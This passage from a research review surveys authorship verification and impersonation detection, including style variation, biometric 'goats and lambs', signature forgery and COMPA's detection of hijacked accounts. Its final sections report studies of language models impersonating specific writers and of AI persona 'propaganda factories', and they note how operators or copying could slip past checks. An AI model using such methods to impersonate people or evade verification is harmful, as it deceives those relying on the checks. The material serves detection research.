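In practice, the mixture was only modestly better than the single average. With the best of six ways of measuring style, comparing with the most similar known text ranked the true author in the top eight 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the single average and 78% for the mixture. With the other measures, the mixture beat the single average by one to five percentage points. The gain may be small partly because style has many dimensions, so few other authors have a style that falls between one person's styles.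 With a measure based on countable features of grammar and vocabulary, the most similar known text worked best, at 15% compared with 8% for the mixture.

The number of components may also differ from the number of styles. Two bell curves will often fit better than one when an author has a single style with a lopsided spread or a few extreme texts. Components could also reflect subject matter. To check how far the system relied on topics, Yadav and colleagues tested it on texts by 2,669 Reddit authors from communities that were absent from those authors' known texts. Success fell from 75% to 68%, so the system kept most of its ability to recognise authors, but this doesn't establish that each component is a style.

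Having more styles did not always make people harder to recognise. Writers on the mailing lists had about half a component more, on average, than writers on Reddit or novelists, yet they were the easiest of the four groups to recognise. Wikipedia's writers had about one component more and were the hardest. A checker also doesn't need a huge archive to find several styles. With ten known texts per author, the best model already had more than two components on average, and the number stopped growing at about 20 texts.

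### Where people write least like themselves

Yadav and colleagues then looked at the probability the mixture model gave to each text's true author. This was about 0.85 for Reddit users who posted in only a few communities, and it fell quickly as the number of communities rose.

People may adapt their style to each community. The model may also have learned what an author usually writes about, which helps less when the subject keeps changing. The size of the profile probably matters too. Fifty known texts are enough to describe someone who writes in three communities well, but someone who writes in fifty would have only about one text for each. A larger profile might therefore recover some of the loss.

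The probability depends on distinctiveness as well as consistency, although Yadav and colleagues describe its fall as a loss of consistency. Because it is based on a comparison between the true author and every other candidate, it can fall when a text is unlike the author's other texts or too much like somebody else's. Both may happen when someone picks up the habits of many communities.

Consistency in one setting did not carry over to another. Among more than 2,000 people who wrote both encyclopedia articles and discussion pages on Wikipedia, those who were easiest to recognise in articles were hardest to recognise in discussions, and vice versa. This may be partly because the researchers chose known texts to match each person's own mix of pages, so someone who wrote mostly articles would have had few known discussion posts.

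Even within a single book, novelists were least recognisable at the beginning and end and most recognisable just before the middle. Yadav and colleagues suggest that this is because openings and endings have more conventions to follow. The reliability of a check on only a few pages of a disputed novel would therefore depend on where in the book they came from.

In 956 exchanges on the mailing lists, email replies did not shift meaningfully towards the other person's style, although people often adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. Replies were slightly easier to recognise than the same author's opening messages.

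### Styles that move

To study change over time, Yadav and colleagues built a model from each author's earliest 50 texts and applied it to later ones. The probability it gave to the true author dropped sharply within two years on Reddit and the mailing lists. It fell only a little on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where authors were hard to recognise from the start.

Authors might become harder to recognise because their writing grows more erratic, because they add a new style to the old ones, or because their existing styles shift. To find out which, the researchers divided each author's texts into periods, built a model for each period, and tested every model on texts from all of them. Models from late periods recognised other texts from the same period about as well as early models did, which would not happen if people were becoming more erratic. The average number of components also stayed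 about the same.

The position of the styles changed most. The average distance between an author's styles in two periods was 36% greater for periods four steps apart than for neighbouring ones. The difference in how widely the texts spread also grew, by 19% over the same gap. Between their first and last periods, 60% of authors became less varied and 40% became more varied.

If an old profile starts rejecting genuine texts because the author's style has changed, it is better to replace the old samples with recent ones known to be genuine than to loosen the threshold. A looser threshold would still accept impostors who write as the author did ten years ago.

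The speed of change depends on the writer and the kind of writing. In a study of six nineteenth-century French novelists by Cafiero and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang, a verification system gave the true author an average probability of 0.95 for books published within a year of each other and 0.81 for books fifteen years apart. That is a much slower decline than on Reddit, though the two studies used different methods and a novel offers far more text than a post. Novelists may also change more slowly than people chatting online.

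### Accuracy by genre and length

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) is the best recent test across many kinds of writing. It compared 50 methods on a collection of 428,150 texts by 153,825 people, covering ten languages and 66 detailed genres. None of the methods had been trained on the collection. Given one text and 21,808 candidates, the best method placed another text by the same author in its top five only 26% of the time. The lowest equal error rate in verification was 7.6%.

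Those two results are consistent. A false acceptance rate of 7.6% means that about 1,650 of the 21,808 candidates would pass as the author of any given text, so a method can be fairly good at judging whether two texts share an author and still fail to pick the right author from thousands of candidates. The verification figure also makes the method look better than it is, because the comparisons mix ten languages, and any method should be able to tell that a Korean post and a French one probably have different authors. Language differences wouldn't help someone checking a message from a shared office mailbox, whose users usually write in the same language.

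Accuracy varied by genre. The best method for each genre ranked the correct author in its top five 84% of the time for research papers, 54% for literature, 31% for news, 24% for social media, and 9% for media reviews. Researchers may be easy to find because they keep writing about the same subject. They also have fewer rivals in this collection, where social media posts make up 41% of the texts and research papers only a small share. But media reviews are also a small group and were the hardest to match to their authors, so the number of rivals can't fully explain the differences.

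These figures measure how hard it is to recognise authors within a mixed collection, but not whether someone's research papers would identify their forum posts. Experiments in which the same people write in several genres are better evidence on that question, though many of them are small and old. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009), whom Wang cites, had 21 students write in six genres on six topics. A system identified the student 94% of the time when the topic was new to it and 82% when the genre was new. Wang also describes a study by Kestemont and colleagues (2012) in which verification was 96% accurate within prose but 77% between prose and plays.

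A more recent comparison also suggests that a change of subject has a limited effect on verification. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on pairs of German Reddit posts using F1, a score that combines the share of same-author pairs a method finds with the share of its same-author claims that are correct. The average F1 was 0.06 lower when the two posts came from different subject areas than when they came from the same one. Because all the posts came from Reddit, the comparison did not test the larger change from one genre to another.

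Longer texts are easier to check, as the results from Huang and colleagues show:

| Length in tokens | Lowest equal error rate | Author in top five, best method |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10.4% | 19% |
| 11–100 | 7.8% | 22% |
| 101–500 | 6.0% | 44% |
| Over 500 | 4.8% | 54% |

An error rate of 10% on ten tokens seems too low to reflect style alone, and the mixture of languages probably explains much of it. The proportions of each language and genre also vary with text length, so the table doesn't cleanly measure how much extra words help. It does suggest that they help less than they would if each word were independent evidence, since the longest texts are at least fifty times as long as the shortest but the error rate only halves. Words in one document aren't independent because they share a topic, an occasion and a mood, much like messages from a single session.

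Kiefer and colleagues found a steeper improvement. For existing methods, F1 rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1 at 900. A method that always answered "same author" would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, so 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds. Many of the longer samples combined several posts by one person, so they covered more occasions as well as more words. This may partly explain the difference from the table. Several short messages from different days are probably more useful to a checker than one long message.

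The method also has to suit the length of the text. Kiefer and colleagues compared methods by text length, and a language model they had trained on a mixture of mostly short texts did best up to about 100 words. It stopped improving at around 500 words and then got worse.

### Variation as a sign of several authors

If two assistants write a colleague's messages, the messages will probably vary more than if the colleague wrote them all. In *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, Rosenthal and Yoon (2011) tried to infer from variation in style how much Supreme Court justices relied on their law clerks. Justices publish opinions under their own names, but each has clerks, usually recent graduates who serve for a year, and some justices reportedly let them do much of the writing. The researchers reasoned that a justice who relied more on clerks would have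 a more variable style.

They counted 63 function words, such as "the", "of" and "which", in opinions from 1991 to 2009. Such words say little about a case's subject. For each opinion i and word j, they compared the actual count cᵢⱼ with the count eᵢⱼ that they would expect if the justice used that word at the same rate in every opinion. With K opinions, the chi-squared ratio is

[1 / (63 × (K − 1))] × Σ (cᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)² / eᵢⱼ

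summed over all opinions and words, with every other word in the opinion lumped together as one extra category. The ratio is about 1 if the counts differ only by chance, and it rises when the justice's rates really change from one opinion to the next.

Anthony Kennedy, who had a reputation for relying on clerks, had a ratio of 4.12 for majority opinions, compared with 3.13 for Antonin Scalia, who had a reputation for writing his own. To check whether the difference was due to chance, Rosenthal and Yoon drew 100 opinions at random from each justice, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results. Kennedy's ratio was higher in more than 99.99% of the comparisons.

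So Kennedy's opinions do score higher, but part of the gap comes from their length. Suppose a justice uses "of" for 5% of words on average, and that this rate varies between opinions with an SD of half a percentage point. For that word, the ratio will be about 2 if the opinions are 2,000 words long and about 3 if they are 4,000, although the justice is equally variable in both cases. More generally, for opinions of w words, an average rate p and an SD of τ between opinions, the ratio is about

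1 + w × τ²/p

Kennedy's opinions were longer than Scalia's. A rough correction is to subtract 1 from each ratio and divide by the average length in thousands of words:

| Justice | Words per opinion | Chi-squared ratio | Excess over 1 per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 5,331 | 4.12 | 0.59 |
| Stevens | 5,996 | 3.94 | 0.49 |
| Souter | 5,638 | 3.77 | 0.49 |
| Ginsburg | 4,712 | 3.66 | 0.56 |
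| Thomas | 3,877 | 3.55 | 0.66 |
| Breyer | 3,804 | 3.31 | 0.61 |
| Rehnquist | 3,743 | 3.22 | 0.59 |
| Scalia | 4,536 | 3.13 | 0.47 |

Kennedy still varies more than Scalia after the correction, but he no longer stands out from the others, and Thomas and Breyer now rank above him. The correction may be too strong, because a long opinion can cover more topics and even out some of its own variation. Still, a ranking that changes this much is a weak basis for deciding who relied on clerks.

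The strongest support for the clerk explanation comes from dissents, which justices are more likely to write alone. Kennedy's and Scalia's dissents were similar in length and had nearly the same ratio, 2.51 and 2.46. If Kennedy were simply a more variable writer, his dissents should vary more than Scalia's too. Rosenthal and Yoon note that dissents also tend to be more focused, which could reduce variation whoever writes them.

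They also tested the idea by pooling opinions from justices they believed wrote their own. The ratio usually rose, but not by much. Scalia, Rehnquist and Breyer together scored 3.46, well below Kennedy alone. If pooling three authors adds so little variation, it is hard to infer the number of authors from a high ratio.

Novels show the same problem more clearly, because their authorship is not in doubt. Rosenthal and Yoon cut several novels into 2,000-word pieces, which removes the effect of length. Single novels by Austen, Dickens, Dumas, Conan Doyle and Carroll scored between 1.73 and 2.06, and pairs of them scored between 1.95 and 2.39. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* scored 2.68 by itself, higher than any of the pairs. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* scored 3.00, but is a poorer example because the researchers left it in whole chapters, which are much longer.

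One person can therefore vary more than two people combined. The results from Yadav and colleagues suggest this is not surprising, since about four in five of the writers they studied needed more than one component. Rosenthal and Yoon mention that some justices may naturally vary more, some may edit their clerks' drafts more heavily, and some clerks may be better at copying the justice's style. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need writing of the same form and length that the justice certainly produced alone.

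The pattern of variation might be more informative than the amount. Clerks usually leave after a year, so if they did much of the writing, opinions from the same year should be more alike than opinions from different years. Rosenthal and Yoon compared the amount of variation in the first half of the court's yearly sessions with that in the second half, and the amount in the 1990s with that in the 2000s. They found no significant difference for any justice, but neither comparison tests whether opinions group by year. For the colleague with two assistants, a similar test would be whether the style changes with the assistants' shifts.

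### Accounts that vary too little

Unusually low variation can also be suspicious, since an impostor who matches someone's average may fail to match their spread. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, proposes this as a way to find social media accounts run by AI. Olejnik wrote short descriptions of eight invented personas, each with a political position, a tone and a way of communicating. Four language models small enough to run on consumer hardware then played each persona, replying separately to 180 posts from a Reddit debating community and to the comments that had best answered them, for a total of 11,520 replies.

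Another language model scored how strongly each reply expressed the persona's politics, on a scale from 0.9 to 4.6. For the typical persona, the standard deviation of this score was about 6% of its average, across all topics and all four models. Olejnik calls this excessive consistency and recommends looking more closely at accounts that keep the same position and rhetoric in very different conversations.

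Olejnik had no human accounts for comparison, so these results can't show whether 6% is unusually low. Political campaigners may be just as steady, in which case a check that flagged steadiness would produce many false alarms. The score also measures political commitment more than style. Someone can express the same opinion in many ways, so a steady score would not show whether the wording was repetitive. The models also had explicit instructions to stay in character, which accounts for part of their consistency.

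Some personas were also steadier than others. For a far-right persona with a sympathetic, analytical manner, the SD was 23% of the average. A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging most human accounts might miss that persona, and an operator could make the others less regular by changing the instructions from one reply to the next.

A fairer test would apply the same measure to people and AI personas who post in the same number of communities. The people Yadav and colleagues studied became harder to recognise as they joined more communities, which gives some reason to expect a difference between the two groups. An account that sounded exactly the same in fifty communities would be unusual, though some people probably write that way.

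## Being hard to recognise and being easy to imitate

False rejections burden the genuine person, while false acceptances harm both that person and whoever relies on the check. A person can be hard to recognise without being easy to imitate, or the reverse. Someone with a short, plain signature may write it the same way every time, so a check rarely rejects it, but a forger can copy it easily. Someone else's signature may be too elaborate to copy but vary so much from week to week that the check often rejects it.

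### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Researchers in biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, use animal names for these differences. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) defined four types of user for systems that recognise voices. Sheep are ordinary users, for whom the system works well. Goats are hard to recognise and cause a large share of the false rejections. Lambs are easy to imitate, so a randomly chosen stranger is unusually likely to pass as one of them. Wolves are good at passing as other people. Nobody in the study was trying to copy anyone, so its impostors were what signature researchers call random forgeries.

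The voices came from recorded telephone calls, and the system used one threshold for everybody. To limit the effect of equipment, the researchers looked only at women who had used the same type of microphone. At a threshold where the system rejected 1% of genuine samples, the most goat-like quarter of the 39 speakers caused 75% of the false rejections. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were at most 535 genuine trials, so 1% is about five errors, and the researchers had ranked the speakers using the same scores.

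Doddington and colleagues found no correlation between how hard speakers were to recognise (the goat ranking) and either how easy they were to imitate (the lamb ranking) or how easily they passed for others (the wolf ranking), although 39 speakers are too few to rule out a weak correlation.

The goats' scores were lower on average than other people's but did not vary more, much like those of the employee in the earlier example whose genuine messages always scored between 0.60 and 0.75. The goats' voices may still have varied more, because samples that vary widely tend to be further from the stored voice, which lowers the average score.

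### Whether the labels belong to people

*The Biometric Menagerie* (Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc, 2012) objects that the labels describe stored samples and system settings, not people. One person may have several stored samples, only one of which resembles many strangers' samples. The distinction between wolves and lambs can also be arbitrary. If a system gives two samples the same score regardless of their order, two people whose samples match can each pass as the other, and the scores don't show which of them is the wolf.

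Twelve tests on iris images used two ways of encoding an image, three code sizes and two ways of setting the threshold. Each test identified one stored sample as the leading wolf and one as the leading goat. Seven different samples were the leading wolf at least once, and none led in more than four tests. The leading goat varied less, with the same sample leading in eight tests. One eye supplied the leading wolf in one test and the leading goat in another.

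The labels may still be meaningful despite these tests, because the top place can change even when the rest of the ranking hardly moves. It makes sense that goats would be more stable than wolves, because how often a system rejects someone depends mainly on that person's own samples, while how often strangers match them also depends on who else is in the database.

Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti (2016), in *On Hunting Animals of the Biometric Menagerie for Online Signature*, also found that labels depend on the system. When they switched from comparing signatures point by point to comparing overall features, many more people were hard to recognise ("goats") or easy to imitate ("lambs"). Doddington and colleagues themselves doubted that speakers fall into distinct types. They expected a continuum, and thought that some of the differences might come from people's telephones. "Goat" and "lamb"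 are safest used as descriptions of how a particular system, with a particular threshold, handles someone's samples.

### Three properties of a signature

Signatures are useful for studying these problems because researchers can collect genuine examples, other people's signatures and deliberate copies. *Distinctiveness, Complexity, and Repeatability of Online Signature Templates* (Sae-Bae, Memon and Sooraksa, 2018) studies signatures recorded on tablets and phones, which capture the movement as well as the finished shape. It measures three properties, each meant to predict a different error.

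Distinctiveness predicts how often random forgeries pass. For features such as the speed and direction of the pen, it measures how far someone's signatures lie from what random movement would produce, relative to how much both vary. Complexity predicts how often skilled forgeries pass. It is higher when speed and direction change a lot during the signature, and when those changes are consistent from one signature to the next. Repeatability predicts false rejections, and is the inverse of the average difference between later genuine signatures and the stored ones:

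repeatability = n / Σ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference for the i-th of n later signatures.

Variation therefore counts against a signer in all three measures. But distinctiveness and complexity use only the variation among the stored signatures, while repeatability also depends on how the person signs in later sessions.

The measures predicted their corresponding errors with mixed success. The rank correlation between distinctiveness and the scores of random forgeries was 0.50 to 0.57 with the most accurate verification method, but only 0.17 to 0.34 with another. The correlation between complexity and the scores of skilled forgeries was about 0.2 to 0.3 when the forgers were chosen at random. With one of the methods, it fell almost to zero when two experienced forgers traced over a moving image of the signature. Repeatability was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.62.

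In one dataset, 178 people signed on their own phones or tablets over six sessions. Sae-Bae and colleagues used one threshold for all of them and reported what happened when they removed the tenth with the lowest distinctiveness or repeatability. The error rates for the removed groups, some of which follow from the rates before and after removal, were:

| Signers | Genuine signatures rejected | Random forgeries accepted |
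|---|---|---|
| All 178 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 18 least distinctive | 1.1% | 15.9% |
| 18 least repeatable | 36.0% | 3.2% |

The least distinctive signers were lambs but not goats, and the least repeatable were goats but not lambs. Nobody was in both groups.

The verification method probably explains much of this contrast. It divides each difference between a new signature and the stored ones by the standard deviation of that feature in the person's stored signatures. If the stored signatures vary a lot, the method tolerates large differences, so it rarely rejects the person but accepts more forgeries, which tends to make the person a lamb. If someone signs consistently at enrolment but differently later, the tolerance is too narrow and the method often rejects them, which tends to make them a goat. Sae-Bae and colleagues show an example of such a signer from another dataset.

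### Variable signatures and skilled forgers

The two problems may be more closely linked when forgers practise. In a dataset of 94 people, Sae-Bae and colleagues' method rejected 22% of genuine signatures from the nine least repeatable signers. It accepted about 2% of random forgeries of their signatures (the average was 3%) and about 9% of skilled forgeries (the average was 6%). Nine people are too few for much confidence in the higher rate for skilled forgeries.

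Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti studied the link with a measure called personal entropy. A statistical model divides a person's signature into N portions, and the measure combines the entropy Hᵢ of the pen positions in each portion with the signing time T:

personal entropy = (1 / (N × T)) × Σ Hᵢ

The result, averaged over the person's genuine signatures, is high for short, simple signatures that vary a lot and low for long, complex, stable ones. *A novel personal entropy measure confronted with online signature verification systems' performance* (Houmani, Garcia-Salicetti and Dorizzi, 2008) had already reported a clear relationship between this measure and the performance of three kinds of verification system.

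The 2016 study used 25 genuine signatures and 25 skilled forgeries for each of 100 people. People with high personal entropy had the most false rejections with both verification methods. Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti measured how easy each person's signature was to forge by calculating the relative entropy between the genuine signatures and the forgeries. A low value meant that the forgeries were close to the genuine signatures.

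Five of the 100 people were both goats (hard to recognise) and lambs (easy to forge). Another 17 lambs were among the easiest people to recognise, and 12 people were easy to recognise and hard to forge. Nobody was both hard to recognise and hard to forge. Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti point out that a skilled forgery can match a highly variable signature better than a genuine example does.

Five people are too few to establish a general rule, and the study doesn't separate the effects of variation from those of simplicity. A short flourish gives a forger little to learn, even if its owner always draws it the same way. Forgers' own impressions of difficulty are mixed. *Exploiting Complexity in Pen- and Touch-Based Signature Biometrics* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Pepe and colleagues in which 17 people tried to forge a simple signature and a complex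 one. Beforehand, 15 expected the complex signature to be harder, but afterwards 12 said the simple one was harder.

A better model of each signer can also reduce the disadvantage of variable signatures. For *Enhancing Security on Touch-Screen Sensors with Augmented Handwritten Signatures*, Abazid, Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti (2020) collected signatures from 74 people on a tablet and trained a separate statistical model for each person. Against skilled forgeries, the equal error rate was 7.2% for people with high personal entropy, 5.9% for the middle group and 6.9% for those with low entropy. The researchers say this kind of model absorbs much of the variation in a person's signature. However, they calculated each group's rate at its own threshold, so a single threshold for everybody might still have treated the groups unequally.

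Asking people to add their date and place of birth to their usual signature made a much larger difference. The equal error rate fell to 0.17% in the high-entropy group and to zero in the low-entropy group. People in the high-entropy group still signed variably, but each attempt gave the system more evidence.

### Detecting hijacked social media accounts

A check on social media accounts faces the same two problems. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, tested COMPA, a system that looks for messages that don't fit an account's history. It uses seven features:

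- the hour of posting
- the application that sent the message
- its language
- its topic, judged by hashtags
- the websites it links to
- the users it mentions or addresses
- whether those users belong to the same local network

COMPA scores each feature of a message from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual), then compares the weighted sum of the scores with a threshold. Not every feature was available on both networks in the study, Twitter and Facebook.

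If an account has posted 12 messages in English and nine in German, the average is 10.5 per language. A new message in English scores 0 because English is above that average. One in German scores about 0.57, which is 1 minus German's share of past messages, and one in Russian scores 1. Applications are scored the same way. If an account has used five applications equally often, all five score 0, so an intruder can use any of them without raising the score. If it has sent 90 messages from one application and ten from another, a genuine message from the second scores 0.9. Variation can therefore help an intruder or cause a false alarm, depending on how evenly the account's past messages are spread across languages or applications.

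Egele and colleagues expected the accounts of news organisations and companies to be consistent enough for COMPA to check one message at a time. They set the threshold so that COMPA would catch four known hijackings, then tested the latest 100 messages from each of 78 such accounts. COMPA flagged no messages from 28 of the accounts, and the median share flagged was 2%. But it flagged 47% of the Guardian's messages and 46% of those from Twitter's own account. Egele and colleagues suspect that several people with different applications and editing habits ran the most variable accounts.

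For comparison, COMPA flagged 4% of messages in a test of one message from each of 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter accounts. The average for the 78 prominent accounts works out at 5.4%, so they were not more consistent as a group. Most were very consistent, but a few were extremely variable. An operator should therefore measure each account's false-alarm rate before checking its messages one by one, instead of assuming any company account is suitable.

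A false-alarm rate of 4% is far too high for a social network. Egele and colleagues collected about 15 million Twitter messages a day, so at that rate COMPA would have flagged 600,000 of them. For ordinary accounts, they therefore looked for groups of similar messages sent within the same hour. Two messages counted as similar if they shared four consecutive words or a similar link. COMPA flagged a group of n messages only if the share that didn't fit their own accounts' histories was greater than

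max(10%, 82% − 0.5% × n)

COMPA flags a group of ten similar messages only if at least eight don't fit their accounts' past behaviour. If each genuine message had an independent 4% chance of not fitting, fewer than one in a billion groups of genuine messages would be flagged. But the messages aren't independent. A popular fitness app, for instance, may post the same words for thousands of users who have never posted through it before. COMPA therefore has a separate rule for established apps that post from templates.

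When it grouped messages by their wording, COMPA flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts in 9,362 groups. The researchers could not confirm a hijacking in 377 of those groups (4%), which contained 12,382 accounts (3.6% of those flagged). On Facebook, 3.3% of flagged groups and 3.6% of flagged accounts were false alarms. These percentages are shares of the alarms, whereas the 4% for single messages is a share of all messages tested. COMPA built 7.25 million account profiles, and the number of Twitter accounts flagged by mistake equals about 0.2% of that total.

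Other evidence supports the Twitter results. In *COMPA*, the 2013 paper that introduced the system, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues found that 76% of the messages COMPA had linked to hijackings were no longer online three months later, compared with 18% of a sample from groups it had considered harmless. False alarms were also less common for accounts with a longer history.

Because of this grouping, however, COMPA can't catch an intruder who posts a single malicious message from one ordinary account, according to the 2013 paper.

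### A real hack and a staged one

In April 2013, an intruder used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. Automated trading programs reacted within seconds, and the US stock market briefly lost $136 billion. COMPA flagged the message when Egele and colleagues later tested the system on it. The hour and language were normal for the news agency, but the intruder posted from Twitter's website without a link, while the agency usually posted through an application called SocialFlow and included one.

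This was one of the four hijackings the researchers had used to set the threshold, so it isn't an independent test of whether COMPA would catch a new one. The account's consistency still mattered, because the same threshold flagged none of the agency's 100 recent messages.

Three months later, the restaurant chain Chipotle posted twelve strange messages, and news sites reported that someone had hijacked its account. The only difference COMPA found from the account's usual behaviour was that the messages didn't mention other users, and it raised no alarm. Chipotle soon admitted that it had staged the incident for publicity. The messages had come through SocialEngage, the application its staff normally used.

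COMPA was right about Chipotle, but an intruder with access to the company's SocialEngage account could have posted the same messages and also passed. The sending application was the most heavily weighted feature on both networks. Twitter attaches the application's name to each message, so an intruder can't fake it by changing the wording. The name is therefore partly a record of where the message came from, and a check on style alone should be expected to do worse than COMPA did.

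### How a threshold turns a goat into a lamb

Suppose a check gives an ordinary user's genuine messages an average similarity score of 0.80 and a goat's an average of 0.65. Impostors imitating either user average 0.40, and all the scores have an SD of 0.10. A common threshold of 0.64 rejects 5% of the ordinary user's messages and about 44% of the goat's, and accepts only about 1% of impostors. To reject just 5% of the goat's messages, the operator must lower that user's threshold to 0.49. About 20% of impostors then pass, so the goat is now easy to imitate (a lamb).

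Giving everyone the same false rejection rate by loosening the threshold for people who are hard to recognise (goats) turns them into people who are easy to imitate (lambs). The goat in this example is no more variable than anyone else, and a more variable one would let in even more impostors. The policy is harmless only if impostors also score lower against that person, as they did in the earlier example of the two employees. Doddington and colleagues found no link between being hard to recognise and being hard to imitate, so an operator can't assume that a goat has this protection.

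A common threshold doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Sae-Bae and colleagues used one, but their method scaled each score by the signer's own variation, so it was more lenient with people whose stored signatures varied more. Antal and colleagues (2018), cited by Abazid and colleagues, studied finger-drawn signatures and found that personal thresholds cut the equal error rate against skilled forgeries from 25% to 9%. Even with that lower overall rate, forgers might now be able to imitate a few people easily.

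An operator can instead set each person's threshold to give the same false acceptance rate. The system will then still often reject a goat's genuine messages, so the goat needs another way to get them accepted, such as enrolling again over several sessions or supplying more writing each time. COMPA's rule for ordinary accounts ignores unusual messages unless similar ones appear elsewhere. This spares variable users many false alarms and still catches large campaigns, but it leaves every ordinary account open to an intruder who posts only once.

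## Whether language models can pass as a particular writer

A forger can now give a language model a few of someone's messages and ask for another in the same style. Unpredictability might make a writer harder to imitate, because the model has no single style to copy and has to guess which one suits the occasion. It might also make forgeries harder to detect, because a check that accepts everything the writer produces will also accept poorer copies. Both effects may occur at once, and most experiments so far can't separate them.

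### GPT-4o against six verification methods

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They gave it samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite another text as if that person had written it. It imitated 76 writers of emails from the company Enron, 46 writers of text and chat messages, and 60 writers of tweets. Within each of these three groups, every imitation started from the same text by an uninvolved writer, so differences in content couldn't explain why some imitations did better than others. The prompts ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them.

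Six verification methods then compared each imitation with the target's known texts. Three used countable features, such as short runs of characters, and three used neural networks. Their scores are on different scales, so Zeng and Nini converted each score into a log-likelihood ratio (LLR). A positive LLR supports the same author, a negative one supports different authors, and one near zero supports neither. An LLR is calibrated if it accurately reflects how much more likely the score is for two texts by one author than for texts by two authors. With base-10 logarithms, an LLR of 1 should mean that the score is ten times as likely. Researchers calibrate a method by fitting a logistic regression to its scores on cases where the authorship is known, which sets a and b in LLR = a + b × score.

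Most of the imitations had negative ratios, whatever the prompt. A network called STAR gave the strongest rejections, while the averages from another, AdHominem, were near zero and therefore inconclusive. The methods' results were least decisive for emails and most decisive for tweets. No prompt consistently did better than the simplest one.

Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than ordinary texts by other people. On the emails, the rejection rate was 69% higher for LUAR, the third network, and 40% higher for a method that looks for shared runs of nine characters. These increases are relative, and no rate can exceed 100%, so LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of ordinary emails by other people, and the character method at most 71%. Both were therefore weak checks even against people who weren't trying to imitate the writer.

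Zeng and Nini think this is partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. They measured the share of distinct words in each text, the entropy of its words, and how well it compressed, since repetitive text compresses better. On all three measures, the imitations were more varied than the target's own writing. People reuse favourite words and phrases, and the character method depends on those repetitions. The networks may have been responding to the same difference, in which case they were partly detecting AI text instead of comparing authors. Zeng and Nini left the model's randomness at its default setting, so they did not test whether less varied output would have passed more often.

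This variation differs from the kind that makes a colleague unpredictable. A colleague who is terse on Monday and chatty on Tuesday can still reuse the same phrases on both days, whereas GPT-4o failed to do so within a single text.

A minority of imitations could still have passed even with an average ratio below zero. If the solved cases used for calibration contained only human writing, the ratio compares the target with other people, not with a machine copying the target, so it would overstate the evidence for the target whenever an imitation was good. Zeng and Nini did not report whether consistent writers were easier or harder to imitate.

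### Six newer models and 100 consistent reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026) compared writers in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* Between December 2025 and January 2026, they asked six models to imitate people who reviewed products on Amazon. An earlier related study, Thompson and Ishihara's *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime* (2025), tested ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 on 50 reviewers. According to Zeng and Nini, ChatGPT failed in that test because it reverted to its own exaggerated vocabulary.

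Gupta and Ishihara used a version of LUAR to turn reviews of about 700 words into lists of numbers, and measured the distance between two reviews as 1 minus the cosine of their lists. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.2648. Each model was given three reviews by the person it was imitating and then wrote about a different kind of product. Each model produced 400 imitations, using two sets of reviews and two prompts for each of 100 people.

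| Model | Average distance from target's reviews | Passed as the target | Exact sentences copied | Correlation with target's own spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% | 1,433 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% | 28 | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.435 | 0% | 14 | 0.45 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% | 5 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% | 81 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% | 40 | 0.38 |

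The order of the two GPT models is doubtful. GPT 5.2 Pro's averages for the two prompts were 0.466 and 0.451, which would give an overall figure of about 0.458 instead of 0.435 and put it behind GPT 5.2.

A random stranger's review would probably have passed as the target writer's more often than imitations by five of the six models. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, the separation that Gupta and Ishihara report implies that about 7% to 10% of reviews by different people fall below the threshold, compared with 2.5% of imitations by Claude, the second-best model. This fits Zeng and Nini's finding that LUAR rejects machine imitations more readily than other people's writing.

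Gemini 3 Pro did much better, but largely by copying. Its imitations each contained between three and four sentences that exactly matched the target's reviews. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's reviews with the other three, they found only 58 exact matches among all 100 people. Gemini also reused sentences with small changes, in one case replacing "fitbit" with "the developers". The more detailed prompt, which told the models not to copy sentences or phrases, cut GPT 5.2 Pro's exact matches from 13 to one but Gemini's only from 743 to 690.

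A checker can catch copied sentences by searching for them in the texts that the forger used. If the checker has only other texts by the same person, the search will find nothing, and the copied phrases will sound right because the person really wrote them.

### Why consistent writers looked easier to imitate

The last column of the table compares each person's consistency with how close the imitations came. Gupta and Ishihara measured consistency by the average distance between a person's six reviews. The positive correlations mean that imitations of less consistent people tended to be further from those people's own reviews. The correlation was statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek, where it narrowly missed significance. How much a person's style differed from other people's had no reliable effect on how close the imitations came. The researchers conclude that consistent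 authors are easier to imitate, and suggest that verification systems may be more vulnerable when the target writes consistently.

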